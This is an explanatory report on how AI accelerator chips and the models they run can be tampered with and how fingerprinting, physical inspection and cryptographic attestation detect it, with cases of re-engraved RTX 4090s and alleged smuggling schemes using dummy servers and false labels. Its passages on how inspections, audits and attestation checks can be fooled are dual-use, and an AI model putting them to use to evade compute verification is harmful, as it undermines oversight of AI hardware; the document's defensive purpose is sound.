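# Tampering with AI accelerator chips, and how far hardware fingerprinting and certification can detect it

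## Accelerators, models and the three things to check

AI accelerators are chips built to do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly. Most large AI systems run on them, often in data centres that the people relying on the answers don't own. An operator may tell a hospital, a regulator or another party to an international agreement that a certain model runs on a certain chip, and they usually can't check this directly. The statement can be false in several ways. A dealer can sell an old chip under a newer chip's name, a technician can change its settings, a factory can build a malicious circuit into it, or an operator can load a cheaper model without changing the hardware.

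Hardware fingerprinting and certification are two ways of detecting such tampering. Fingerprinting measures a property of a chip or its output and compares the result with a record. Certification relies on signed statements. A device certificate is a manufacturer's statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given chip, and a product certification is an evaluator's statement that a design met a security standard.

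### From weights to an answer

To the hardware, a trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, with instructions for combining them. The input, such as a picture or a passage of text, also arrives as numbers. The chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". The result is a set of raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer.

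A toy model sorts road signs into two classes, "stop" and "right of way". It has reduced a picture to two numbers, (2, 1). The weights are (3, −1) for "stop" and (1, 2) for "right of way", so the logits are 3×2 − 1×1 = 5 and 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the model outputs "stop". If the first "stop" weight changes from 3 to 2, the "stop" logit drops to 3 and the output becomes "right of way". Changing a single weight is less likely to alter a real model's output, but a small number of changes can be enough. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) needed to change only 30 weights to make a traffic-sign model misclassify specially marked stop signs.

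A classifier like this one picks the highest logit. A language model converts its logits z into probabilities, usually with the formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which would give 73% and 27% in the toy case. It then draws one token (a word or piece of a word) from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, as the textbook's chapter *All About Transformer Inference* describes. Two untampered runs of the same model on the same chip can therefore produce different text, so verification is easier for someone who can compare logits than for someone who sees only the finished answer.

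The weights of a large model do not fit in the chip's working memory, so they sit in larger memory next to it and stream in piece by piece. Another chapter, *How to Think About TPUs*, works through an example with 200 billion weights spread over 32 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip must read its 12.5-gigabyte share for every token, which takes about ten milliseconds. The weights therefore keep passing through the chip's wiring after software has finished checking the model file, and a malicious circuit on that path can change them.

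Accelerators come in a few families. Graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, began as graphics chips and can be programmed for many kinds of parallel work. Custom AI chips give up much of that flexibility; a tensor processing unit (TPU), for example, is basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to fast memory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory without a fixed circuit, and its owner loads a configuration file, the bitstream, that defines one. Identifying an FPGA accelerator therefore means identifying both the chip and its bitstream. Accelerators also depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found that security researchers had concentrated on GPUs and given little attention to TPUs and newer designs.

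### From design file to data centre

Hardly any company makes an accelerator from start to finish. According to SEMI, the semiconductor industry association, a single chip may involve design teams in several countries, vendors of design software, licensors of ready-made circuit blocks, mask shops, foundries, packaging and test houses, and distributors.

At the design stage, engineers combine their own circuits with licensed blocks called IP cores. The designer, the vendor of a block, or someone who intercepts the files on their way to the next company can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. A Trojan has a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the harm.

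The finished layout then goes to a foundry, usually a separate firm, because few designers can afford a modern fabrication plant. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that a dishonest foundry, or one rogue process engineer at an honest one, can insert, replace or alter logic cells in ways that are hard to detect. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, describe simpler frauds, in which foundries secretly make extra chips, copy the design, or pass on wafers that should have been discarded.

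A packaging company cuts the wafer into individual chips (dies), encloses each one and runs the final tests. A dishonest company can sell chips that failed as good ones, or mark a chip with a higher grade than its test results justify.

Next, an integrator mounts the chips on boards, loads firmware, chooses settings and builds the server. It can fit counterfeit parts to save money, or load altered firmware. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) considers firmware and configuration changes most plausible during programming, repair and refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming can hide them. It considers hardware Trojans most plausible during design or manufacture. The paper is about microcontrollers, which are much simpler chips, but similar kinds of companies handle accelerators.

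Guin and colleagues attribute most of the risk during delivery to unauthorised distributors. They cite reports that used parts, reclaimed from electronic waste and sold as new, made up over 80% of reported counterfeits. The figure is more than a decade old and covers all kinds of electronic components. It also includes only detected cases, so it would omit a well-hidden Trojan.

The parties involved change once the chip is in operation. In *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems*, Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues (2020) distinguish the customer who owns the input data, the service provider who owns the model, and the infrastructure provider who owns the machines. They assume that any of them may be malicious or collude with another. Whoever controls the host computer chooses which weights go to the chip. Operation also includes maintenance, and every replacement part or firmware update brings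 back the tampering risks of an earlier stage.

### Identity, integrity and workload

The statement "this model runs on this chip" contains three claims: the chip is the declared one (identity), nobody has altered it beyond the changes the declaration allows (integrity), and it runs the declared model (workload).

Official guidance sometimes merges the first two. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a delivered device as having integrity if it is genuine and all changes to it were authorised and expected. The part about authorised changes is worth keeping, since a declared firmware update changes a device without harming its integrity. Including genuineness in the definition is less helpful here, because a check can establish whether a chip is genuine without examining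 its circuits.

Warnecke and colleagues added a Trojan to a commercial accelerator design. The Trojan replaces a few weights on their way into the multipliers. A chip made from that design would leave the real factory with its real marking and could carry a valid device certificate, so its identity would be genuine even though its integrity was compromised.

Confirming a chip's integrity does not establish its workload either. An operator can buy an unaltered H100, declare that it runs a large model, and run a smaller, cheaper one instead.

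Confirming that the workload is correct does not confirm the other two either. Someone who has declared new chips can run the declared model on older ones that together have enough memory, and the answers will look much the same but arrive more slowly.

Integrity is also the most awkward claim to define, because "unaltered" means unchanged from some reference. A golden reference is a chip, design or output that engineers trust to be clean. The designer's own files can serve as one if a foundry inserted the Trojan. But if the designer inserted it, the chip matches its design and, as Warnecke and colleagues point out, no clean version exists to compare it with.

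The claims also depend on one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which an operator declares where in memory the model and its data will sit, so that software on the machine can check them. The scheme assumes sound hardware, and the same paper notes that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the alternative of re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. This method doesn't rely on the suspect chip's own report, but it covers only the part that is re-run and would probably miss a Trojan triggered by one rare input.

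### Four kinds of tampering

Substitution replaces the declared chip with a different one, and relabelling puts a false marking on a chip. Reconfiguration keeps the chip but changes its firmware, its feature settings or, on an FPGA, its bitstream. Hidden circuits are hardware Trojans. Model swapping runs different weights on the unchanged chip.

| Kind of tampering | Claim it breaks | Access it needs |
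|---|---|---|
| Substitution or relabelling | Identity | Physical possession of the part at some point between the packaging plant and the server rack |
| Reconfiguration | Integrity; also identity, if altered firmware reports a false part number | Administrator rights on the host, a programming connection, or custody during repair |
| Hidden circuits | Integrity; also workload, if the circuit changes weights or results | Design files, a licensed block, the file transfer or the foundry; some designs need a second visit after delivery |
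| Model swapping | Workload | Control of the software that loads the model; no access to the chip's internals |

The access column helps show who could have carried out an attack. Any operator can swap a model during normal operation. The Trojan described by Warnecke and colleagues requires access to the chip's design or manufacture, and later to the deployed machine to load the false weights. They consider this within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations.

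Some cases fit more than one row. A malicious circuit can reach an FPGA inside its bitstream, which makes it a hidden circuit delivered by reconfiguration. An attacker can also corrupt the weights in memory, which is in effect a very small model swap. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) treats memory outside the chip as a separate target, open to attackers who cannot touch the accelerator. Operators routinely round weights to fewer digits to save memory and time, a step called quantisation. Whether the rounded copy counts as the declared model depends on the declaration, which should state the precision.

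The word "label" is ambiguous in this field. It can mean the chip marking, which is the part number, serial number or sticker meant to identify a piece of hardware, or the class label, which is the category a model assigns to an input, such as "stop sign". Either can be false. A counterfeiter can sand down a commercial-grade part and print a military grade on it, and a Trojan can make a model classify a stop sign as "right of way". A genuine marking is no evidence that the class label is correct, and a correct class label is only very weak evidence that the marking is genuine.

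### Three fingerprints and two error rates

"Fingerprint" also has more than one meaning. An individual fingerprint distinguishes one chip from others of the same model by manufacturing variation, the small physical differences that remain within the factory's tolerances. *CPU-Auth* (2026) requires the measured property to vary enough between devices to single one out, and to stay stable over time and under changing conditions. The verifier also needs an earlier measurement, and recording it is called enrolment. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes taking this measurement before the chips go on sale and asking each chip to repeat it afterwards.

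A platform fingerprint is a numerical pattern in a model's outputs that reveals the type of chip and software that produced them. Chips round their results, and different chips and programs add the same products in different orders, so a logit of 5 may come out as 5.0001 on one system and 4.9998 on another. The pattern can't be used to tell apart individual chips of the same type.

A workload fingerprint reveals which model is running. It may come from the outputs, the chip's activity counters or the chip's power use. Power use is a side channel, meaning a physical by-product of computation.

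None of these was designed to test integrity. If a Trojan was inserted at the factory, enrolment records it as part of the chip, and the chip will keep matching that record.

Every fingerprint check makes two kinds of mistake: it rejects some genuine chips or models and accepts some wrong ones. A chip warms up and ages, so a genuine one never gives quite the same reading twice, and two different chips may read almost alike. The verifier therefore has to choose how close a reading must be to count as a match. The false-rejection rate is the share of genuine chips or models that the check rejects, and the false-match rate is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. In an invented example, a laboratory tests 1,000 genuine chips and 1,000 wrong ones. With a strict threshold, it might reject 50 of the genuine chips and accept 1 of the wrong ones, giving a false-rejection rate of 5% and a false-match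 rate of 0.1%. With a looser threshold, it might reject 5 and accept 20, giving rates of 0.5% and 2%. Neither rate is useful without the other, since a check that accepts everything has a false-rejection rate of zero.

It also matters which wrong chips the laboratory tried. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a fingerprint that stayed stable under heavy load and differed between two GPUs. These were different products, however, and the paper acknowledges that the result does not show that two units of the same product can be told apart. The choice of wrong AI model matters in the same way, because a quantised copy of the declared model is much harder to reject than an unrelated one.

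Searching a register for a match is riskier than checking a chip against one named record. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a wrong chip compared with a single record passes once in a thousand times. If the verifier instead accepts a match with any of 1,000 enrolled chips, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent. These figures are for a wrong chip picked at random, so a forger who can measure many chips and send the closest match has a better chance of passing.

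## Inspecting hardware for false markings, counterfeits and decoys

To establish a chip's identity, an inspector normally starts with the cheapest check, reading the papers that came with it, and then examines the hardware from the outside in. The order is the same for a new delivery and a later audit, but an audit is harder because the machines may be in use and the owner may not let anyone stop or open them.

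### From the papers to the running machine

The costs below are rough estimates for one server.

| Step | What the inspector compares | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and serial numbers | Invoices, shipping records and serial numbers with the manufacturer's list | Minutes, often without a visit | Forged papers; a valid number on the wrong hardware |
| Outside markings | Stickers, engravings and casing with those of a genuine unit | Minutes on site | A good replica; a false marking on a similar chip |
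| Package and board under magnification | Position of small components, surface finish, solder | An hour or more; someone must take off the cooler, which may void the warranty | A careful copy; changes inside the chip |
| Reported identity | The name and numbers that the running chip sends to the host computer | Minutes, once the machine runs | Altered firmware; parts that never start |
| Memory and speed | Usable memory, data rate and arithmetic speed with the specification | Up to an hour of machine time | A substitute of similar speed; hidden circuits |

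Serial numbers are mainly useful for finding duplicates. If machines in two warehouses carry the same number, at least one machine is mislabeled. But if someone copies a number onto a replica and the original machine disappears, no duplicate turns up, and the number still matches the manufacturer's sales list.

The inventory should also list individual chips, because one sticker on a baseboard can cover several of them. The Wire China, reporting on a smuggling case, describes an order for 300 Nvidia baseboards carrying 2,400 GPUs, or eight per board.

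Once a machine is running, software on the host can read each GPU's name and serial number. Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool lists them in seconds. The inspector should boot the machine from their own drive, because the operator's software could display false information. Even then, the results depend on the chip's firmware, which someone may have altered. A cryptographic challenge, in which the chip signs a fresh random number with a secret key, is much harder to fake.

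Memory size is quick to check, but different chips can have the same amount. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 graphics cards both have 24 gigabytes, and by Nvidia's specifications their memory speeds differ by only about 8%. A test of arithmetic speed distinguishes them easily, because the 4090 can do more than twice as many operations per second. The H100 and the older A100, both data-centre chips, each come with 80 gigabytes, but their memory speeds differ more. At the speeds Nvidia lists for the fastest versions of each, reading all 80 gigabytes once takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds and an A100 about 39.

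A chip can't finish a job faster than its circuits allow, so a good result on a speed test shows that the machine has at least the declared computing power, provided the work stayed on that machine. A bad result is more ambiguous, because a genuine chip also slows down when hot or badly configured. A faster chip that someone has deliberately slowed down will pass as a slower one.

### Older chips sold as RTX 4090s

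Repair technicians have documented a series of fake consumer graphics cards, especially RTX 4090s. A genuine RTX 4090 contains an AD102 chip. The fakes contained a GA102, the chip from the previous generation of cards. Counterfeiters had removed its marking and laser-engraved "AD102" in its place.

Old GA102 chips are plentiful. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes them as pin-compatible with the newer chip, meaning that they fit the contacts on its board. But heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*, about another fake, describes the older chip as wired differently, so that the combination only looks like a graphics card. Neither card could work. Boards are also easy to find. According to heise online, export restrictions have created a grey market in which traders move GPUs from gaming cards onto new boards for AI data centres, and some of the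 stripped cards are then sold.

Thubron's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* describes four cards that reached a Chinese technician in 2025. A customer had paid an overseas seller 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for each card, and none of them worked. Three were fakes built with older chips, whose dies the forgers had re-engraved to pass as the AD102. The first clue was a small QR code on the substrate, the circuit board that carries the die. The forgers had not altered this code, which sits in the very bottom-left corner on a real AD102 and slightly higher on the older chips.

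The other clues were also on or near the package. One card had a protruding capacitor (a small component that steadies the supply voltage) where only the older generation has one. Another had a green substrate and a thin, badly attached metal frame. The first card's memory chips were also fake. The fourth card was genuine, and it ran again after the technician replaced two memory chips and some capacitors.

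heise online reported a better forgery. Tony, an experienced American repairer, received a supposed Asus RTX 4090 that produced no picture and had short circuits all over the board. Those symptoms usually mean someone has removed the GPU and memory, but the board had none of the usual traces, such as discolouration from heat. Under a microscope, he found a spot of glue and some missing components. The GPU carried the correct full marking, AD102-300-A1, but the capacitors on its package belonged to the older generation. Someone had also sanded the memory chips and marked them as GDDR6X, the type a real RTX 4090 uses. Tony's informed guess is that only a graphics-card factory could do work of this quality.

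Forgers correct their mistakes, so a published list of telltale details goes out of date. Tom's Hardware named the position of one resistor as the only remaining way to tell the two chips apart. Thubron reproduces a June 2025 post about a fake that had its capacitors and QR code in the right place but was identifiable by the colour of its substrate and a loose frame. It is safer to check the whole package for any difference from a known genuine one.

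Software could not have exposed these cards, because a card that never starts doesn't report a name, memory size or speed. To a buyer, it just looks defective. Thubron mentions an earlier RTX 4090, bought on Amazon, that arrived with a "shipping damage" sticker and turned out to contain an RTX 4080 GPU. A buyer who believes such a sticker will attribute the fault to shipping. An inspector should therefore record a dead card as unidentified, even if its markings look genuine.

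If a substituted card does start, software can identify it quickly. In an unverified comment under the Tom's Hardware article, a reader describes a card sold as an RTX 4080 Super that turned out to be an RTX 4070 Ti, although its serial number matched the box. The buyer returned it with screenshots from GPU-Z, a free diagnostic program.

None of this gives a false-match rate. The technicians saw only cards that had already failed, so they would never have seen a convincing fake that worked. Three of the four cards were fake, but one customer supplied all four, so this is weak evidence of how common fakes are in the market. These were also consumer cards, whereas an H100 has its memory in the same package as the processor, so forging or inspecting one would involve different details.

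### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Two US criminal cases involve false markings on data-centre hardware, and neither required forging a chip. The larger concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The details below are allegations.

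*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia, at the defendants' direction, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the export licence that US law requires. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

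The purchases led Super Micro's compliance team to put shipments on hold and begin audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

They also allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports an allegation that one auditor never looked at the machines. Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummies while the auditor was elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer had paid for.

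In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce came to verify the purchases itself. Prosecutors say that before the visit, Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, and then packed the dummies into Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that he is to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026) writes in a blog post, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia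 Chip Case*, that Liaw's trial is set for March 2027, but that date needs confirmation from the court. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) described the alleged conduct as a breach of company policies.

If the allegations are right, the defendants prepared for the first two steps of an inspection, with papers for the auditor who asked for them and numbered boxes for the official who came to count. Reading the number on a sticker doesn't confirm which machine is underneath, so an inspector also needs a second reading from the machine itself.

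The dummies did not work, so switching one on would have exposed it immediately. A cryptographic challenge to the GPUs could also expose a working server that contained older chips than those listed on its sticker. If the chip's signed response went directly to the manufacturer or the regulator, the check would depend less on the auditor's honesty.

The main practical objection is that a storage warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run the servers, since one with eight H100s can draw around ten kilowatts at full load. But the inspector doesn't need to start every machine. If the whole stock is replicas, one machine is enough, provided the inspector chooses it. A mixed stock requires a properly calculated sample. The inspector can also bring a suitable test computer or have the chosen server moved to a data centre, as long as it stays in sight on the way.

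### Relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

A false marking can also make a chip look less valuable than it is. Prosecutors allege this in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation in which authorities seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes charges against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Buyers allegedly obtained Nvidia GPUs by pretending that the chips were for customers who needed no export licence. In several US warehouses, people working for Gong then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that didn't exist. The shipping papers listed the goods as generic computer parts.

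A search for counterfeits would probably miss this, because inspectors look for cheap hardware labeled as expensive hardware. The labels also matched the paperwork, so comparing them would have revealed no discrepancy. But relabeling a chip doesn't change what it reports electronically, so connecting one of the GPUs to a computer should have been enough to identify it.

The recipients apparently didn't rely on the labels either. Prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, of helping recruit inspectors to examine the relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics firm. He allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention that the goods were going to China.

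Another defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs, allegedly using papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Hsu also placed the order for 300 baseboards. The Wire China reports that he ordered them from Lenovo for $55.6 million and that the two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions. Because the hardware came from an established supplier, it would have passed an authenticity test at delivery.

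In January 2026 the Texas office said that Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings and that Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February. The relabelling remains an allegation against Gong, and Hsu's plea doesn't prove it.

### Laboratory tests, optical tags and counterfeit-part standards

When an inspection leaves doubts about a part, a laboratory can X-ray it without opening the package. The image shows the outline of the die and the wires or solder bumps that connect it, which the laboratory compares with those of a genuine part. By Nvidia's figures, the GA102 die measures about 628 square millimetres and the AD102 die about 609. This 3% difference is easy to overlook on a repair bench, but a calibrated X-ray image can measure it.

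Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound and can sometimes reveal an old marking beneath a new coating on the plastic packages of parts such as memory chips. X-ray fluorescence identifies the chemical elements in a part, so it can show that the solder or plating differs from what the manufacturer uses.

Decapsulation means removing the package, for example with acid or a laser, to examine the die. Manufacturers often put a name and part code in the die's circuit layers, where a forger can't sand them off. The dies in large GPUs usually lie face down, so taking off the lid exposes only the blank back of the silicon. To see the markings, the laboratory has to detach the die or photograph it through the silicon with infrared light.

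Decapsulation normally destroys the part, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. At the price in Hsu's order, about $23,000 per GPU, opening three chips would destroy nearly $70,000 worth of hardware. The results apply to the rest of the delivery only if the laboratory picked the samples at random and all the chips came from the same source.

These methods find a die that differs from the golden reference, but not the secretly overproduced chips that Guin and colleagues describe, which have the right die in the right package. They can also miss a hidden circuit, because a view clear enough to read a part code may not show a few altered logic cells.

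Optical package tags are markings designed to be impossible to copy. The manufacturer applies a coating with randomly scattered particles, then enrols the tag by photographing the pattern under controlled light and storing the image. Later, an inspector photographs the same spot and software compares the two pictures. Polishing the surface destroys the pattern, and a forger would have to put thousands of tiny particles back in the same places to reproduce it. These tags would be a good defence against the re-engraving in the RTX 4090 cases.

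The tag has to be on the chip from the start, so it doesn't help with accelerators already in use. The inspector also has to remove the cooler to see it. Scratches, dust and heat change how the tag looks, so a buyer should ask for the false-rejection rate on worn genuine tags and the false-match rate on deliberate copies. Even a perfect match identifies only the package, so the buyer still has to trust that the die inside is the original.

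SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries, publishes several standards on counterfeit electronic parts, including AS6081 and AS6171. AS6081 covers how distributors choose suppliers, record where parts came from, inspect and test parts, and deal with suspect ones. A certificate under AS6081 is therefore evidence about the distributor's procedures, and a buyer still needs the test report for the particular delivery.

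AS6171, a standard for test laboratories, sets out methods such as visual inspection, X-ray imaging, decapsulation and electrical testing, and calls for more of them as the risk rises. One part of the standard assesses a test plan by the kinds of defect and counterfeit it covers. The resulting coverage figure shows whether the plan looks for re-marked parts. It is not a detection rate, because it doesn't measure how many re-marked accelerators would pass or how many genuine ones would fail.

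Both standards also suit loose components better than finished servers. An accelerator usually arrives soldered to a board under a heavy cooler, and some of the tests would mean dismantling a working machine. Testing the chips before an integrator mounts them is much easier, but someone can still replace a chip after it passes.

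## Authenticating a chip by its key, and what certification adds

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. A secret key is better identification, because a chip can show that it has the key without revealing it.

The technique relies on digital signatures, which use two matching numbers. The private key sk stays inside the chip, and anyone may know the public key pk. To sign a message m, the chip computes a signature s = Sign(sk, m). The verifier runs Verify(pk, m, s), which returns "true" only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to work out sk from pk with today's computers.

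### How a chip answers a challenge

A forger can generate a matching pair of keys on any laptop, so a signature is only useful if the verifier knows whose key made it. The procedure therefore starts in the factory:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip and issues a device certificate for the matching public key.
2. Later, the verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
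3. The chip measures its firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short string of digits calculated from a file, which changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.
4. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together and sends them back. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate, whether the manufacturer has revoked that certificate, and whether the measurements match reference values for approved firmware.

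A forger who answers with a home-made key fails the certificate check. A replayed report from a genuine chip also fails, because it contains an old nonce. A forger with a leaked key passes both checks until the manufacturer learns of the leak and revokes the certificate. A genuine chip with altered firmware produces a valid signature, but its measurements don't match any reference value.

The comparison with reference values works only if the measuring program reports the true hash, and altered firmware could report the hash of the genuine version instead. Designers therefore put a small program in permanent memory, which updates cannot change. It checks the next program before starting it, and that program checks the one after it.

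### Attestation on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Nvidia provides attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that keeps data and weights out of reach of whoever runs the machine. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three GPU generations with this mode: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. The GPU also needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a software environment whose memory the host computer can't read. The request for the GPU's attestation report comes from inside this virtual machine.

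Much of the design is secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 from patents, Nvidia's open-source code and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU.

Each GPU reportedly has a unique identity key burned into fuses, which the factory can set only once. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at start-up from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

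The verifier receives a chain of five certificates, each signed with the key of the certificate above it, except the root at the top. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root.

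The verifier then checks Nvidia's online status service for revoked certificates in the chain. This request should carry its own nonce, or someone could answer it with a reply from before the revocation. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists that nonce as optional, so whoever sets up the verifier should make sure it is on.

The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference files, which Nvidia signs and publishes. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can put the GPU into its ready state and start work. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists sample reference files, including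 ones for Hopper drivers, network cards and switches.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer using Blackwell checks the signed reports from the processor and the GPU together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence has been validated.

### Reading the result

An overall pass can hide details that matter. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines 31 separate results for each GPU, including whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot is on and whether the debugging facilities are enabled. One field produces a warning if Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, which is a revocation it may later lift. The verifier should decide in advance what to do about a chip with this warning.

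A verifier also has to decide whether to accept a chip in development mode. An ACM Queue article on the H100's design describes three settings for confidential computing: on, off, and "devtools". The devtools setting keeps encryption running but opens the GPU's performance counters to developers, who could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The attestation report includes the setting, so a verifier can reject devtools on a machine meant to be in normal service.

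According to Nvidia's list, the architecture check is valid only for Ampere (the generation before Hopper) and Hopper, although Nvidia advertises attestation for Blackwell and Rubin too. The page probably hasn't been updated to match the software. Anyone verifying Blackwell chips should confirm this with Nvidia beforehand, so that people don't get used to ignoring a failed check.

A fingerprint-style false-match rate is not very informative here, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible. A wrong chip passes only if someone has obtained a genuine key or the verifier has skipped a check. Genuine chips, however, can fail attestation after a repair. Technicians can fix some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise this change as legitimate, so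 the repaired GPU fails. An inspector who sees a mismatch should check the driver version and repair history before accusing anyone of tampering.

Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily make the check independent of Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks an Intel processor's report itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and it returns an error if Nvidia's service is down. A company that rents GPUs may accept this, but two governments checking each other's data centres may be less happy to depend on one American manufacturer.

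### Caliptra's open design

Caliptra is an open-source circuit block that gives a chip its identity and measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project in 2022 under the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Chip designers can build the block into a processor, an accelerator or a network card.

Caliptra's method is similar to Nvidia's. Caliptra derives an identity key from a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer certifies that key. Caliptra then derives further keys from measurements of the firmware, so, as with Nvidia's method, changing the firmware changes the key.

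Caliptra differs from Nvidia's block in two useful ways. Anyone can read its circuit description and firmware, whereas Gu and colleagues had to infer how Nvidia's works. Caliptra also lets the chip's owner burn in random bits after delivery, which it uses to derive an additional key. A factory employee who secretly kept a copy of the original secret couldn't calculate this key. This protects the owner, but it doesn't help an inspector who suspects the owner.

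Even when part of an accelerator's design is published, the rest can remain secret, the manufacturer still signs the certificates, and reading the published design doesn't show that the foundry followed it.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that something holding a genuine key, normally the declared chip, received the nonce and reported certain measurements. This is strong evidence against the frauds in the previous section, because neither a re-engraved older chip nor an empty metal box has an H100 key.

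It also helps with counting. If an operator declares 2,400 GPUs, the inspector can ask for 2,400 reports and check that each comes from a different identity key.

However, the report identifies only the chip, not the card around it. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer was puzzled that two second-hand H100s had the device number of a different H100 version, one that plugs into a server baseboard. A reply explained that attestation could confirm "to a degree of certainty" that a chip was a real H100. But a genuine chip would still pass if someone had moved it from one kind of card to another and got it to work. A buyer who cares about the cooling, the board or the warranty therefore still needs the physical inspection.

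An attestation report also doesn't show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested connections, which are supposed to assure a customer that the server at the other end is genuine and unmodified. The researchers found that a customer could verify a legitimate server while the encrypted data went to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Locating the chip takes a separate check, such as timing the replies.

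The measurements cover firmware and settings, and no record describes the circuits. If a foundry added the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, all 64 hashes could stay the same.

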